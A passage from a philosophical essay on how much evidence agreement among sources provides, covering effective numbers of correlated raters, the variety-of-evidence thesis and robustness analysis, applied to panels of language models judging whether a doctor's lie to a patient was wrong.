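The formula comes from averaging. Suppose n people rate how wrong the doctor's lie was on a scale from 0 to 10, and each rating differs from the right value by an error with variance σ². The variance of their average is (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The average of m independent raters has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because averaging removes the errors peculiar to each rater but leaves the part they have in common. If ρ is 0.25, the limit is 4, and ten raters are worth about 3.1 independent ones, while a hundred are worth about 3.9.

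Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources that give numerical estimates, mainly assuming that the errors follow a joint normal distribution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent models of the same accuracy.

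The formula suits averaged ratings better than yes-or-no verdicts. The effective number of sources is exact for an average, because the variance of an average depends only on the variance of each source's error and the covariance of each pair. But the likelihood ratio of a unanimous verdict depends on the chance that all n sources err together, which the correlations between pairs don't determine.

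In the shared-fault example, if the doctor did nothing wrong, each model condemns with probability 0.24 and any two both condemn with probability 0.088. The correlation is therefore (0.088 − 0.24²) / (0.24 × 0.76), or one sixth, which gives an effective number of 2.25 for three models and 4 for ten. Four independent models with a ratio of 3.4 each would have a combined ratio of about 130, but the true ratio for ten unanimous models is 3.0. As n grows, the effective number rises but unanimity becomes weaker evidence. If the doctor did act wrongly, the correlation is only about 0.01, so no single value of ρ describes the panel.

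Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give a similar warning about majority votes. In one comparison, models chose the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies had an effective number of 1.4, and their majority was right 93 percent of the time. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right slightly less often. They also found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of models, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. The effective number is a useful caution against simply counting sources, but we still need to know which sources fail together and in which direction.

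### When repeating one source seems better than adding another

All this seems to support the old advice to prefer varied evidence. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Many philosophers long thought that probability theory could prove this thesis, but in 2002 and 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann described a model in which it fails.

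Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, restates their result in a simpler form. A source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always gives the right answer. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which answers "wrong" with probability a regardless of the case. We can compare two answers of "wrong" from separate sources with two from a single source asked twice.

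Suppose that r, the chance that a source is reliable, and a, the chance that a randomiser says "wrong", are both 0.2. One answer of "wrong" then has a likelihood ratio of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.16 = 2.25. Two such answers from separate sources have a ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1. If both come from one source, the chance of getting them is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the act is wrong, and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if it is not, because only a randomiser would then say "wrong" twice. The ratio is 0.232 / 0.032 = 7.25, so with these values a second answer of "wrong" adds more support if it comes from the same source than if it comes from a new one.

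This happens because a randomiser would rarely say "wrong" twice in a row. The repetition is evidence that the source is reliable, which also makes its first answer more credible. Agreement from a second source is weaker evidence that the first is reliable. In general, two separate sources give more support than one source repeating itself only if (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half, and here it is 0.64.

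Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. In one of his examples, an economist wants to know whether long unemployment benefits raise French unemployment, and computes the correlation between benefits and unemployment across several countries. The correlation might mislead because some third factor affects both. Running the same command on the same data again would give the same number, which would be no evidence that the third factor is absent. Claveau also discusses OPERA, the physics experiment that in 2011 appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error. Repeating the experiment with an identical setup would not have reassured them, since the same error would have produced the same result. The official explanation turned out to be a defect in the detector. A second group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino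 beam but a different detector, so it could have been right where OPERA was wrong.

He therefore replaces random error with systematic error. An unreliable source now has a fixed bias, with probability a of always answering "wrong" and probability 1 − a of always answering "not wrong". This doesn't change the mathematics for two separate sources, but it changes it completely for one source asked twice, because the second answer must match the first whether or not the source is reliable.

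| Evidence, with r and a both 0.2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One answer of "wrong" | 2.25 |
| Two from separate sources | 5.1 |
| Two from one source, unreliability random | 7.25 |
| Two from one source, unreliability systematic | 2.25 |

If a source's errors are systematic, asking it again adds nothing. Two separate sources are then always better than one source asked twice, provided there is some chance that they are reliable.

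### Degrees of independence

Two language models that learned from overlapping text are partly independent sources. Claveau extended his model to such cases by adding a number for how independent two sources are. It is 0 when the sources are always in the same state (reliable, biased one way or biased the other) and 1 when their states are independent. Confirmation usually rises steadily as this number increases, but he found exceptions, all of which require each source to be at least 82 percent likely to be unreliable.

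There are two kinds of exception. If an unreliable source would probably have answered "not wrong", confirmation can peak a little before full independence. If it would probably have answered "wrong", confirmation can dip as the sources first become less dependent. In that case, a second condemnation can even lower the probability of H, because it is evidence that both sources are biased towards condemning. Claveau suggests that one might read the result as a warning against very weak sources rather than a refutation of the thesis. Full independence still gives more confirmation than full dependence in every case.

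The exceptions are doubtful. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's scale sometimes produces negative probabilities. For example, the probability that the first source is reliable while the second is biased towards "wrong" is about −0.03 percent if a source has a 2.5 percent chance of being reliable, 90 percent of unreliable sources are biased towards "wrong", and the degree of independence is 0.2. Landes concedes that some of Claveau's exceptions involve no negative probabilities, but argues that these come from the peculiar curve Claveau drew between the two ends of the scale.

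Landes's own scale is simpler. It takes a weighted average of the probabilities for fully shared and fully independent states. A value of 0.5 can be read as an even chance that a single cause settles the state of both sources, with their states otherwise separate. On this scale, all of Claveau's exceptions disappear, and more independence always means more confirmation. Landes doesn't claim to have vindicated the thesis. He thinks that is impossible because the thesis fails in other models, including Bovens and Hartmann's. He considered just two reports and one way of grading independence, so he concludes only that degrees of independence do not yet count against the thesis.

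His scale also shows that support grows slowly at first as the sources become more independent. In the example with r and a both 0.2 and systematic error, the ratio is 2.25 for fully shared states, about 2.6 halfway to independence, 3.9 nine tenths of the way, and 5.1 for independent states. Most of the benefit of a second source comes from removing the last of the dependence, for the same reason that a common fault of 2 percent mattered so much for the two groups of three.

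### New questions for an old source

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier distinguish variety among sources from variety among the testable consequences of a hypothesis. They keep Claveau's treatment of systematic error. When they compare the extremes, separate sources still always do better than a single source, but testing a second consequence can be worse than testing the first one again.

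One of their numerical examples fits the doctor's case. Suppose wrongful deception has two signs: the doctor would be ashamed to tell colleagues about it, and the patient later says that she would rather have known. Each sign is present 33 percent of the time if the doctor acted wrongly and 1 percent of the time if not. We ask a source that is 75 percent likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, has a 33 percent chance of being biased towards "yes". If it reports the first sign, the probability of H rises from 50 to 79 percent. Asking about the same sign again leaves it at 79 percent. If we instead ask about the second sign and the source reports that too, the probability drops to 67 percent.

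The drop occurs because the second sign was not very likely even if the doctor acted wrongly. Two reports of rare signs fit better with a source that says yes to everything, so the probability that the source is biased in this way rises from 8 percent to 39 percent after the first report and 67 percent after the second. The effect is milder with separate sources. In another of their examples, a second positive report from a separate source raises the probability of H from 66 to 85 percent if it concerns the same sign, and to 79 percent if it concerns a different one.

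These comparisons require that a sign be more likely to be absent when H is false than to be present when H is true. This condition is not unusual. Claveau and Grenier cite a review in which more medical screening tests met it than showed the reverse pattern.

When they add degrees of independence, the thesis fails in more cases, and more independence between sources can reduce confirmation however reliable the sources are likely to be. A slight increase in variety among consequences fails to raise confirmation in about 28 percent of the combinations of values in their model. They warn against reading such fractions as probabilities, and conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. But these wider results use Claveau's scale, and Landes notes that the negative probabilities recur there. The two numerical examples don't depend on the scale, so this problem doesn't affect them. They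 matter for anyone who questions one language model about several aspects of a case and counts each answer as new evidence.

### Sources that lean

In the models so far, a reliable source never errs and an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth. Osimani and Landes (2021) drop both assumptions in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. Their reliable sources make random errors. Their biased sources give positive reports more often than reliable ones do, whether the hypothesis is true or false, but those reports can still depend on which it is. Osimani and Landes have in mind medical studies whose sponsors want a drug to look good.

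The thesis fails in this model too, but in a considerably smaller area. Whether it fails depends on how often each kind of source gives false positives relative to true ones. Osimani and Landes add in their shorter account, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, that the prior probability of bias does not affect which strategy is better.

In a made-up example, a reliable source has an 80 percent chance of condemning a doctor who acted wrongly and a 20 percent chance of condemning an innocent one, a ratio of 4. For a very biased source, the chances are 98 and 70 percent, a ratio of 1.4. If each source is equally likely to be reliable or biased, two condemnations have a ratio of 3.9 if they come from separate sources and 3.0 if they come from one, so the thesis holds. It fails only if a condemnation from a biased source is better evidence than one from a reliable source.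 If the biased source's chances were 96 and 22 percent, for example, its ratio would be about 4.4, and two condemnations from one source would be slightly better evidence than two from separate sources, with ratios of 17.7 and 17.6. It is a little odd to call such a source biased. Osimani and Landes say that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, in which biased instruments are very biased.

Osimani and Landes's model also fits better with the way a long run of agreement arouses suspicion. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, consistent reports from one instrument never seem too good to be true. Osimani and Landes attribute this to the fact that reliable instruments in that model have neither systematic bias nor random error.

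### Which kind of error a language model makes

The software that runs a language model can either choose the most probable next word each time or draw words at random according to their probabilities. With the first setting, a model that is asked the same question again will normally give the same answer, even if it is wrong. A mistake repeated this way is a systematic error in Claveau's sense, so getting the same answer again adds no support for it.

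With the second setting, training determines the probabilities of the different answers, so the model is not Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser, although its varied answers may make it look like one. If a model condemns the doctor in 95 runs out of 100, we can infer that its probability of condemning is about 0.95, but not whether that is because the doctor acted wrongly or because the model was trained to condemn every lie. A badly trained model can be as consistent as a good one, so consistency is little evidence of reliability.

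The leaning sources of Osimani and Landes seem the best fit for verdicts from different models, or from one model about different cases. Models' shared errors tend to go in a particular direction. On the items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, about half of the mistakes were answers of "contradiction", which was the right answer for only about one in six items overall. Part of the error is also specific to each model. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one model that differed only in their random starting point, and the copies' errors were correlated at less than 0.4. A model that is too hard on lies may also still respond to the facts, for example by condemning a doctor who lies to sell a treatment more often than one who lies to comfort a patient.

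This changes the calculation for large panels. In the revised example, the chance of a shared fault is still 5 percent, but the fault makes each model condemn 95 percent of the time if the doctor acted wrongly and 80 percent of the time if not. The ratio for unanimous condemnation is then about 16 for three models, 22 for six and 25 for ten. It now rises with panel size instead of falling, because even the faulty models provide a little evidence, but at ten models it is still far below the million to one that ten independent models would give.

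A fault that biases models towards one verdict also makes their agreement on that verdict weaker evidence than agreement on the opposite one. If three models all excuse the doctor, the ratio is about 64 in favour of innocence, compared with 16 in favour of guilt if all three condemn, because a fault that pushes towards "wrong" can't explain a verdict of "not wrong". If preference training had instead made the models too ready to excuse people, agreement that the doctor was wrong would be the stronger evidence.

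## Which shared assumptions weaken agreement

Two language models and a hospital chaplain who judge the doctor differ in many ways, but all three use English, and their judgments all assume that the patient has cancer and rely on the same idea of what a doctor is. If every shared assumption weakened agreement, no agreement would show much. Most shared assumptions don't weaken it, and the difficulty is finding the few that do.

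Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists ever have lines of evidence that rest on entirely separate theories. Two instruments may both depend on wave optics, for example. Physicists have confirmed wave optics so thoroughly that we can treat its probability as one and leave it out of the Bayesian network, since no uncertainty about it remains to connect the two results. A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement when there is a real chance that it is false, because its falsehood might explain why the results agree.

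The likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, so the most probable shared errors limit it most. Suppose that, if the doctor did nothing wrong, there is one chance in 10,000 that all the models condemn the doctor because they misread the story, and one chance in 20 that they all do so because they learned too strict a view of lying. The misreading alone would limit the ratio to 10,000, and the strictness alone to 20. Ruling out the misreading would hardly change the overall limit, but halving the chance of undue strictness would nearly double it.

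An assumption can be false without anyone having questioned it. As Stegenga and Menon recount, Fitz-James, who named the mesosome in 1960, used several fixation techniques and both light and electron microscopes, and even reported seeing mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. Few people at the time would have listed sample preparation as a doubtful assumption.

### Triangulation as a test for artifacts

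Kuorikoski and Marchionni define triangulation as using several independent methods to check whether an apparent phenomenon is an artifact of one of them. They separate this step, which infers a phenomenon from data, from the later step of explaining the phenomenon with a theory. The first step requires causal reasoning about how each method produced its data and what else could have produced them. Two methods can therefore share a great deal and still work for triangulation, as long as they don't share an error that would produce the result in question.

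In their extreme case, any two experiments depend on oxygen, because the scientists have to breathe, but nobody worries that oxygen explains why the results agree. So a shared assumption weakens agreement only if it is open to doubt and could produce the verdict by itself. For example, two models may have picked up the same wrong survival rate for a disease. That mistake weakens their agreement about the doctor only if it makes the deception look worse than it was.

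Kuorikoski and Marchionni's main example comes from economics. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. People sometimes refuse unfair offers, which suggests that they care about fairness for its own sake. But they might be carrying over habits from ordinary life, or trying to play a strange game correctly. Scanning their brains while they play the same game adds little on this point, because anything odd about the laboratory that causes the refusals will also cause the brain activity. Brain scans and counts of refusals are quite different methods, but they share this source of error. Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest changing the experiment, giving players a drug that alters their emotional responses, or asking them why they refused.

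Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that investigators can learn about particular sources of error by experiment, so they don't need a general criterion for picking out the problematic assumptions. They are replying to critics who object that nobody has such a criterion. Neuroscientists, for example, came to trust functional MRI after they stimulated a macaque's brain directly and saw the corresponding change in the images, although they did not fully understand the physics of the signal. Investigators can sometimes run a similar test on a language model by changing a suspected cause and seeing whether the verdict changes.

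### Diversity relative to a rival explanation

The calculations in the previous section graded sources by how independent they were. Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong measure of diversity in robustness analysis, even when treated as a matter of degree. The experiments with pollen and mineral dust were far from independent, but in his view they were fully diverse in the way Perrin's argument required. He sees no clear reason to think less dependent experiments would have served Perrin better.

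The experiments with mineral dust ruled out an explanation that the pollen experiments had not, that the motion came from a vital force in living matter. Schupbach bases his definition of diversity on this kind of elimination. Ways of detecting a result are diverse, relative to a target explanation and its competitors, to the extent that we can order the detections so that each new one discriminates between the target and some competitor not yet ruled out. A new detection discriminates if the target would explain well why the new method gives the result, and the competitor would explain well why the method doesn't, if it didn't.

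On this definition, how diverse two sources are depends on which rival explanation we want to rule out. Pollen and mineral dust are diverse sources for ruling out a vital force, but not for ruling out the possibility that evaporating water stirs up the grains, because both experiments used water.

To make "explain well" precise, Schupbach uses a measure of the power with which a hypothesis h explains evidence e:

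ε(e, h) = [Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not-e)] / [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not-e)]

The value is 1 if h guarantees e, −1 if h guarantees that e won't happen, and 0 if h makes no difference to e.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni regard this as a different strategy, but one compatible with their own account. Changing only the type of pollen controls only for errors connected with that kind of particle, whereas triangulation varies as many relevant causes as possible, partly to guard against errors that nobody has thought of. The advantage of changing one thing is that if the result disappears, we know where the fault was. Thompson (2020), in *Robustness in the Life Sciences*, separates the two more sharply, arguing that triangulation is inference to a common cause and that a prominent account of diversity describes the elimination of rivals instead. The mesosome is a good reason to want both strategies, because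 eliminating rivals could not have exposed the fixative until someone suspected it, but a method that happened to avoid fixation might have.

### Testing one written rule

Suppose a company trained two models with a written rule to treat every lie to a patient as wrong, and both models condemned the doctor. The rival explanation, R, is that the rule produced both verdicts and would have done so whether or not the doctor acted wrongly.

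Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that a target explanation has to include the reliability of the source. In Harris's example, a person's weight does not by itself explain the reading on a scale, because the scale must also be working. The target, T, is therefore that the doctor acted wrongly and that the models condemned the doctor because they can recognise wrongs of this kind. The table applies Schupbach's five conditions, with E for the existing verdicts and N for the new one.

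| Condition | What Schupbach requires | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Past detections | Earlier means have produced the result | Two of the company's models condemned the doctor |
| Success | Both the target and the rival explain those detections | Recognising a wrong would lead to condemnation, and so would the rule |
| Competition | The target and the rival cannot both be true, or the target explains nothing further about E once we accept the rival | If the rule produced the verdicts regardless of the truth, the models were not recognising a wrong |
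| Discrimination | For some new means, the target strongly explains getting the result and the rival strongly explains not getting it | The company can train another version of the model without the rule |
| New detection | The new means gives the result | The version without the rule condemns the doctor too |

The new version shares its text, its design and most of its training with the old ones, so it is a good test of this rival explanation. A survey of patients would also be free of the rule's influence, but if the patients excused the doctor, we would not know which of the many differences between them and the old versions was responsible. The company would have to train the new version without the rule from the start, and if raters had followed the rule when they scored answers, someone would have to redo those ratings.

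From the success and discrimination conditions, Schupbach derives that N is nearly certain given T and E, and nearly impossible given R and E. If T and R exclude each other and O stands for every other explanation, his result for the gain in T's probability can be written as

Pr(T | E and N) / Pr(T | E) ≈ 1 / [Pr(T | E) + Pr(O | E) × Pr(N | O and E)]

Suppose that after the first two verdicts T has a probability of 40 percent, R 40 percent, and O 20 percent, where O is the possibility that training led the models to condemn every false reassurance, whether or not it was wrong. If the version without the rule condemns the doctor, R is ruled out and T rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 percent. But O also rises, from 20 to 33 percent, because the new version was trained on the same text. Ruling out one rival explanation also raises the probability of any rival that the test could not rule out.

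The probability that the doctor acted wrongly rises less than the probability of T. If it was 50 percent before anyone consulted a model, it stays there if the verdicts came from the rule or the text. The first two verdicts brought it to 70 percent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), and the new one brings it to 83 percent. If the version without the rule had excused the doctor, R would be nearly certain and the probability would fall back to 50 percent, which would not show that the doctor acted rightly.

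Ruling out the rival R raises the probability of T more if R was more plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier evidence better. If R had started at 5 percent and T at 75 percent, ruling out R would have raised T only to 79 percent.

T and R cannot both be true here, because T includes the claim that the models can recognise wrongs. If T claimed only that the doctor acted wrongly, it would be compatible with R, since a rule can produce a correct verdict. The second form of Schupbach's competition condition covers rivals that are compatible with the target. While such a rival remains plausible, the earlier detections support the target less than they otherwise would. Eliminating the rival restores the lost support.

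Agreement from the new version would show that the models can condemn without the rule, but the rule may still have contributed to the original verdicts. Lehtinen makes a similar point about Schelling's model of segregation in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. Either mild preferences about neighbours or racist city planning might be enough to segregate a city. Deriving segregation without planning makes planning a less likely cause but does not rule it out.

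Lehtinen also objects to the requirement that the target make the new result nearly certain. If modellers are almost sure that a result will survive a change of assumption, they must already think the assumption is irrelevant, so they learn almost nothing when the result survives. This objection seems too strong for the doctor's case. Condemnation by the new version is nearly certain only if T or O is true. Its overall probability was 60 percent, so it is informative when it occurs.

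But the requirement excludes some useful sources. Suppose we want to test O using a model trained only on writing from places where doctors were expected to keep bad news from patients. Even if T is true, that model might condemn the doctor only 30 percent of the time, because its training text would bias it towards acquittal. If the chance is 2 percent when O is true, a condemnation would favour T over O by 15 to 1, although the source does not meet Schupbach's condition. An acquittal would be very weak evidence. Lehtinen's rules do not require near-certainty. They let modellers raise their confidence in the remaining assumptions whenever a result survives without an assumption that might have been necessary. The gain is larger the more strongly they had suspected that the result depended on that assumption.

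### Sorting what the sources share

Some shared assumptions are so well supported that there is no point in varying them. One is that every source understands the language of the story, which anyone can check by asking a model to retell it. The facts of the case are another, as long as the question is about the story as told, in which the cancer had spread and the doctor knew it but said otherwise. In a real case, the facts might be doubtful. If the hospital's notes left out that the patient had asked not to hear bad news, every source that relied on them could condemn the doctor for the same bad reason.

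The assumptions worth varying are the doubtful ones, which a sensible person could reject and which would lead to condemnation even if the doctor did nothing wrong. They include the company's rule and the assumptions that patients always want the truth, that comfort never justifies a lie, and that whatever a medical code forbids is wrong.

We can often vary the doubtful part of an assumption and keep the rest. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, give the example of economic models that explain why industry gathers in a few places. Some of these models make the cost of transport proportional to distance, while others assume that a fraction of the goods melts away on the journey like an iceberg. All of them assume that cost rises with distance, which is realistic. The falsehoods that each version adds should be independent of one another. Similarly,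 two sources might both assume that a deceived patient loses some control over her life, which few people would deny, while one treats that loss as decisive and the other weighs it against her comfort. If both still condemn the doctor, the verdict doesn't depend on treating the loss as decisive. But as with the models of segregation, this supports the verdict only if the shared part of the assumption is sound.

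Sources must share a few assumptions, or they would be answering different questions. If one source uses "wrong" to mean illegal and another uses it to mean disloyal to the profession, their matching verdicts are not agreement about whether the doctor acted wrongly. The sources must also judge the same thing, such as the act rather than the doctor's character. But even a necessary assumption can be false. Every source that answers the question in the intended sense assumes there is something for moral verdicts to be right about, so no choice of sources will reveal whether that assumption is false. Their agreement supports the verdict only if the assumption is true.

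People can easily mistake a doubtful assumption for a necessary one. Someone might insist that "wrong" means "against a person's autonomy" and then consult only sources that use the word that way. One check is whether a person could reject the assumption and still be arguing about whether the doctor acted wrongly. A physician who thinks that kindness sometimes outweighs candour rejects this definition but is clearly still arguing about the same question, so the definition is one of the assumptions to vary.

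### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits experiments such as those on Brownian motion. She argues that it fails for models that make incompatible assumptions about the same system when the aim is to confirm that their shared result is true of that system. Her main example is the philosopher Eric Winsberg's application of the account to climate simulations. Two simulations represent cloud formation in incompatible ways, and both imply that the climate's equilibrium sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, is above 2 °C. Winsberg holds that the second simulation helps rule out the possibility that the first one's treatment of clouds produced the result.

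On Schupbach's account, the target would have to be that sensitivity is above 2 °C and that both simulations can detect this by more than luck. Luck has to be excluded because a model's accidental success gives no reason to trust it on another occasion. In one of Harris's examples, a model predicts the right concentration of a drug in the blood even though it assumes that the liver breaks down the drug, when the kidneys process it.

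Harris then describes an investigator questioning people about a murder. At most one person in Room A saw the crime, and anyone who didn't see it can only guess or lie. The first two people both name suspect 1. The investigator can't explain their agreement by supposing that both saw the crime. Someone who thinks that only one of two incompatible simulations could be right, except by luck, likewise has no target explanation for their agreement.

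In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer in either case. Once the first person names suspect 1, the second must too. No rival explanation predicts a different answer, so the second answer adds no evidence. Harris compares this to believing that the difference between the simulations doesn't matter. She argues that being unsure which room this is doesn't help the investigator either, since one room lacks a target explanation and the other lacks a rival.

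Agreement in Room A is still good evidence. Suppose there are four equally likely suspects and five people in the room. Exactly one of the five saw the murder and will tell the truth, and the others guess at random. As one person after another names suspect 1, the probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 25 percent to 40, 55, 70, 85 and finally 100 percent, because the witness is more and more likely to be among those who have spoken. Harris concludes that the agreement is what matters in such cases, and that we don't need to explain it. She adds that applying this reasoning to real models requires some idea of how well the chosen models cover the plausible ones.

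Two ethical theories that give different reasons why lying is wrong may be like the people in Room A, if at most one of the theories can be correct. Two copies of the same language model, set to give their most probable answer, are like the people in Room B.

### What a defender can reply

A defender could say that Room A is too strict a comparison for most incompatible sources. Dethier points out in *The Unity of Robustness* that Newtonian physics and general relativity rest on incompatible assumptions, yet both give extremely accurate answers about a wide range of phenomena. Their agreement about those phenomena isn't luck, and two moral theories could likewise contradict each other about the basis of morality and both be reliable in judging doctors who deceive patients.

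The comparison with Room B leaves out the possibility that two inadequate simulations are wrong in different ways. Harris reasons that if the differences between two simulations don't affect whether they are adequate, they don't affect the result either, which is plausible if both are adequate. But someone who thinks that either both simulations work or neither does could have a rival explanation, that neither works, and a second matching answer would be surprising if that were true. Room B has no such rival only because Harris stipulates that everyone there will give the same answer.

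The reply seems strongest for an investigator who doesn't know which room this is. Harris herself compares this position to a very common one in science. Schupbach's conditions concern the investigator's own probabilities, and an unsure investigator can give some probability both to a target explanation possible only in Room B and to a rival possible only in Room A. Suppose the two rooms are equally likely, Room A is as before, and the people in Room B have an even chance of having seen the crime. (If they did not see it, they have agreed on a name at random.) The target is that suspect 1 is guilty and that both the first person and the next one saw the crime, which has a probability of 25 percent after the first answer. The rival, that this is Room A and the first person was only guessing, has a probability of 40 percent. The next person is certain to name suspect 1 if the target is true,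 but has only a one in four chance of doing so if the rival is true. If the next person names suspect 1, the target rises to 40 percent and the rival falls to 16 percent. One in four is not "nearly impossible", but the chance would be lower with more suspects, and the reasoning is the kind that Schupbach describes.

Likewise, testing the version without the company's rule was informative because we didn't know beforehand whether the rule affected the verdict.

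If these replies fail, Harris has still refuted only one explanation of why agreement counts. Dethier uses a more general formula:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B) × S₁ / S₀

S₁ is Pr(A and B | H) divided by Pr(A | H) × Pr(B | H), and S₀ is the same quantity given not-H. The last factor, S₁/S₀, depends on how the sources' reports are correlated, not on whether their assumptions are consistent. With these numbers, one answer in Room A has a ratio of 2 and the last factor is about 0.92, so two matching answers have a ratio of about 3.7. One answer in Room B has a ratio of 5 and the last factor is 0.2, so two matching answers still have a ratio of 5. The formula handles both rooms without a target or a rival, but the investigator has to know the correlations already, and looking for rival explanations is one way to learn them.

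*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to an earlier paper by Harris, distinguishes raising confidence in a result from reaching high confidence in it. A result can gain some support by surviving a change of assumption, even if the sources are not independent. High confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. In the doctor's case, removing one rule raised the probability that the doctor acted wrongly from 70 to 83 percent. That probability would approach certainty only if similar tests also covered the training text, the raters and anything else that could have produced the verdict.

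## Whether moral judgments can be treated as measurements

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a source is more likely to condemn the doctor if the doctor acted wrongly than if not. This treats a verdict like a thermometer reading, which is useful because a different temperature would probably have produced a different reading. Treating verdicts this way requires that each source do better than chance on the question, and that the moral fact, or something closely tied to it, help explain the source's verdict. Philosophers have attacked both premises, and if either is false, even a thousand agreeing verdicts may be no evidence about whether the doctor acted wrongly.

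### Adding support by repetition

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects all "convergence arguments", his term for arguments that conclude a claim is true because several procedures yield it.

Defenders usually require that the procedures be conditionally independent, so that only the truth links their results. Hudson thinks this requirement is far too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experiment supports some claim, and the experimenter runs it again tomorrow. If the claim is true, Hudson argues, the chance of a positive result tomorrow depends only on how well the experiment detects the truth, not on today's run. The second run therefore counts as new evidence, as does every later run, and repetition alone raises support towards its upper limit. Since scientists can't get strong support just by repeating an experiment, Hudson concludes that something is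 wrong with the defenders' argument.

But repeated runs are seldom conditionally independent. Conditional independence must also hold when the claim is false, as Hudson acknowledges later in the same paper. If the claim is false and today's run supported it anyway, the cause of the error, such as a badly set dial, will probably still be there tomorrow. Repetition does not expose this kind of systematic error, which Claveau described.

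Hudson comes close to this reply when he suggests that repetitions of the same procedure share causes unrelated to the truth, so one should compare very different procedures. He treats this as a defect in the appeal to conditional independence, but the full condition already rules out such shared causes.

Some repetition helps. Suppose a source has a 10 percent chance of a standing bias that makes it always answer "wrong", and otherwise makes random errors but is right more often than not. If most of a very long run of its answers are "wrong", the likelihood ratio is about 1 / 0.1, or 10, which raises even odds to a probability of 91 percent. More repetition can't improve on that. If a second source with a separate 10 percent chance of the same bias were also asked many times and mostly answered "wrong", the ratio would rise to 100 and the probability to 99 percent. Hudson argues that there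 is no need to vary procedures that are at least minimally reliable, because repeating one is enough. Both sources here are reliable in his sense, but varying them still makes a large difference.

### When varied reasoners agreed that the sun circles the earth

Hudson also criticizes Levins's idea that truth lies at the intersection of independent lies. He imagines interviewing people in the street in the sixteenth century. One accepts the Church's teaching that the sun circles the earth. Another has read Copernicus and found his arguments unconvincing. A third has no interest in the Church and has never read Copernicus, but has studied Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer whose system put the earth at the centre. All three hold the same false belief, each for reasons that were sensible at the time.

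One could object that the Church influenced all three. Hudson answers that the second and third didn't need the Church to reach their view. He adds that the same objection would count against people today who have three different reasons for thinking the earth circles the sun, since they too live in a culture that takes the answer for granted.

Hudson infers that convergence has no purely logical value if it can lead to a falsehood. This standard is too strict, because any evidence short of proof can mislead. The example works better as a warning about the first premise. These three would have been about as likely to think the earth stood still whether or not it did, because the ground feels steady and the sun seems to cross the sky in either case. Their likelihood ratios were therefore close to 1, however sensible they were in general. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets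 fairly well, so someone who relied on it could correctly predict where Mars would appear next month without knowing whether the earth moved. A source has to do better than chance on the particular question, and a good record on related questions doesn't guarantee that.

This also answers Hudson's comparison with today. Galileo saw Venus go through phases that are hard to fit into an earth-centred system, so his report depended on which system was right. Three people who merely absorbed the modern view from their culture add little to one another's evidence, but that view came from observations that could have turned out differently.

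People may agree on some moral judgments for reasons unrelated to whether those judgments are true. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief, and almost everyone else thinks that morality doesn't demand this. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that even if Singer and Unger are right, it is easy to explain why people reject their view. Accepting it would mean giving up nearly everything or admitting to being a terrible person. So the popular verdict would probably be popular whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, a verdict that goes against the interests of those who give it is better evidence. For example, doctors who condemn comforting lies to patients give up an easy way to avoid painful conversations, so self-interest is a poor explanation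 of their verdict.

### Reporting different things about one object

Hudson would replace convergence arguments with what he calls coherence arguments. An investigator uses each procedure to find a different property of the same object, rather than using several procedures to derive the same claim. If one procedure shows that an object tastes sweet, another that it is whitish inside and a third that it is crunchy, the object is probably an apple.

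Hudson sees several advantages in this. A poor method is of little use for confirming what a good method has already shown, but it may detect a property that the good one can't. False claims also tend to stand out. For example, a central, motionless earth fits badly with the phases of Venus and with the moons of Jupiter, which circle Jupiter rather than the earth. Hudson says the aim is a richer account of the world, not a higher probability for a single claim.

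But "this is an apple" is a single claim, and the three reports raise its probability. If each report is three times as likely when the object is an apple as when it isn't, and the reports are otherwise independent, then all three together are 27 times as likely when it is an apple. If they all came from one person who had already decided that the object was an apple, they would fit together just as well but be very little evidence that it was one. So a coherence argument also needs sources that don't share their errors. Claveau and Grenier studied a similar strategy, in which several consequences of one hypothesis are tested.

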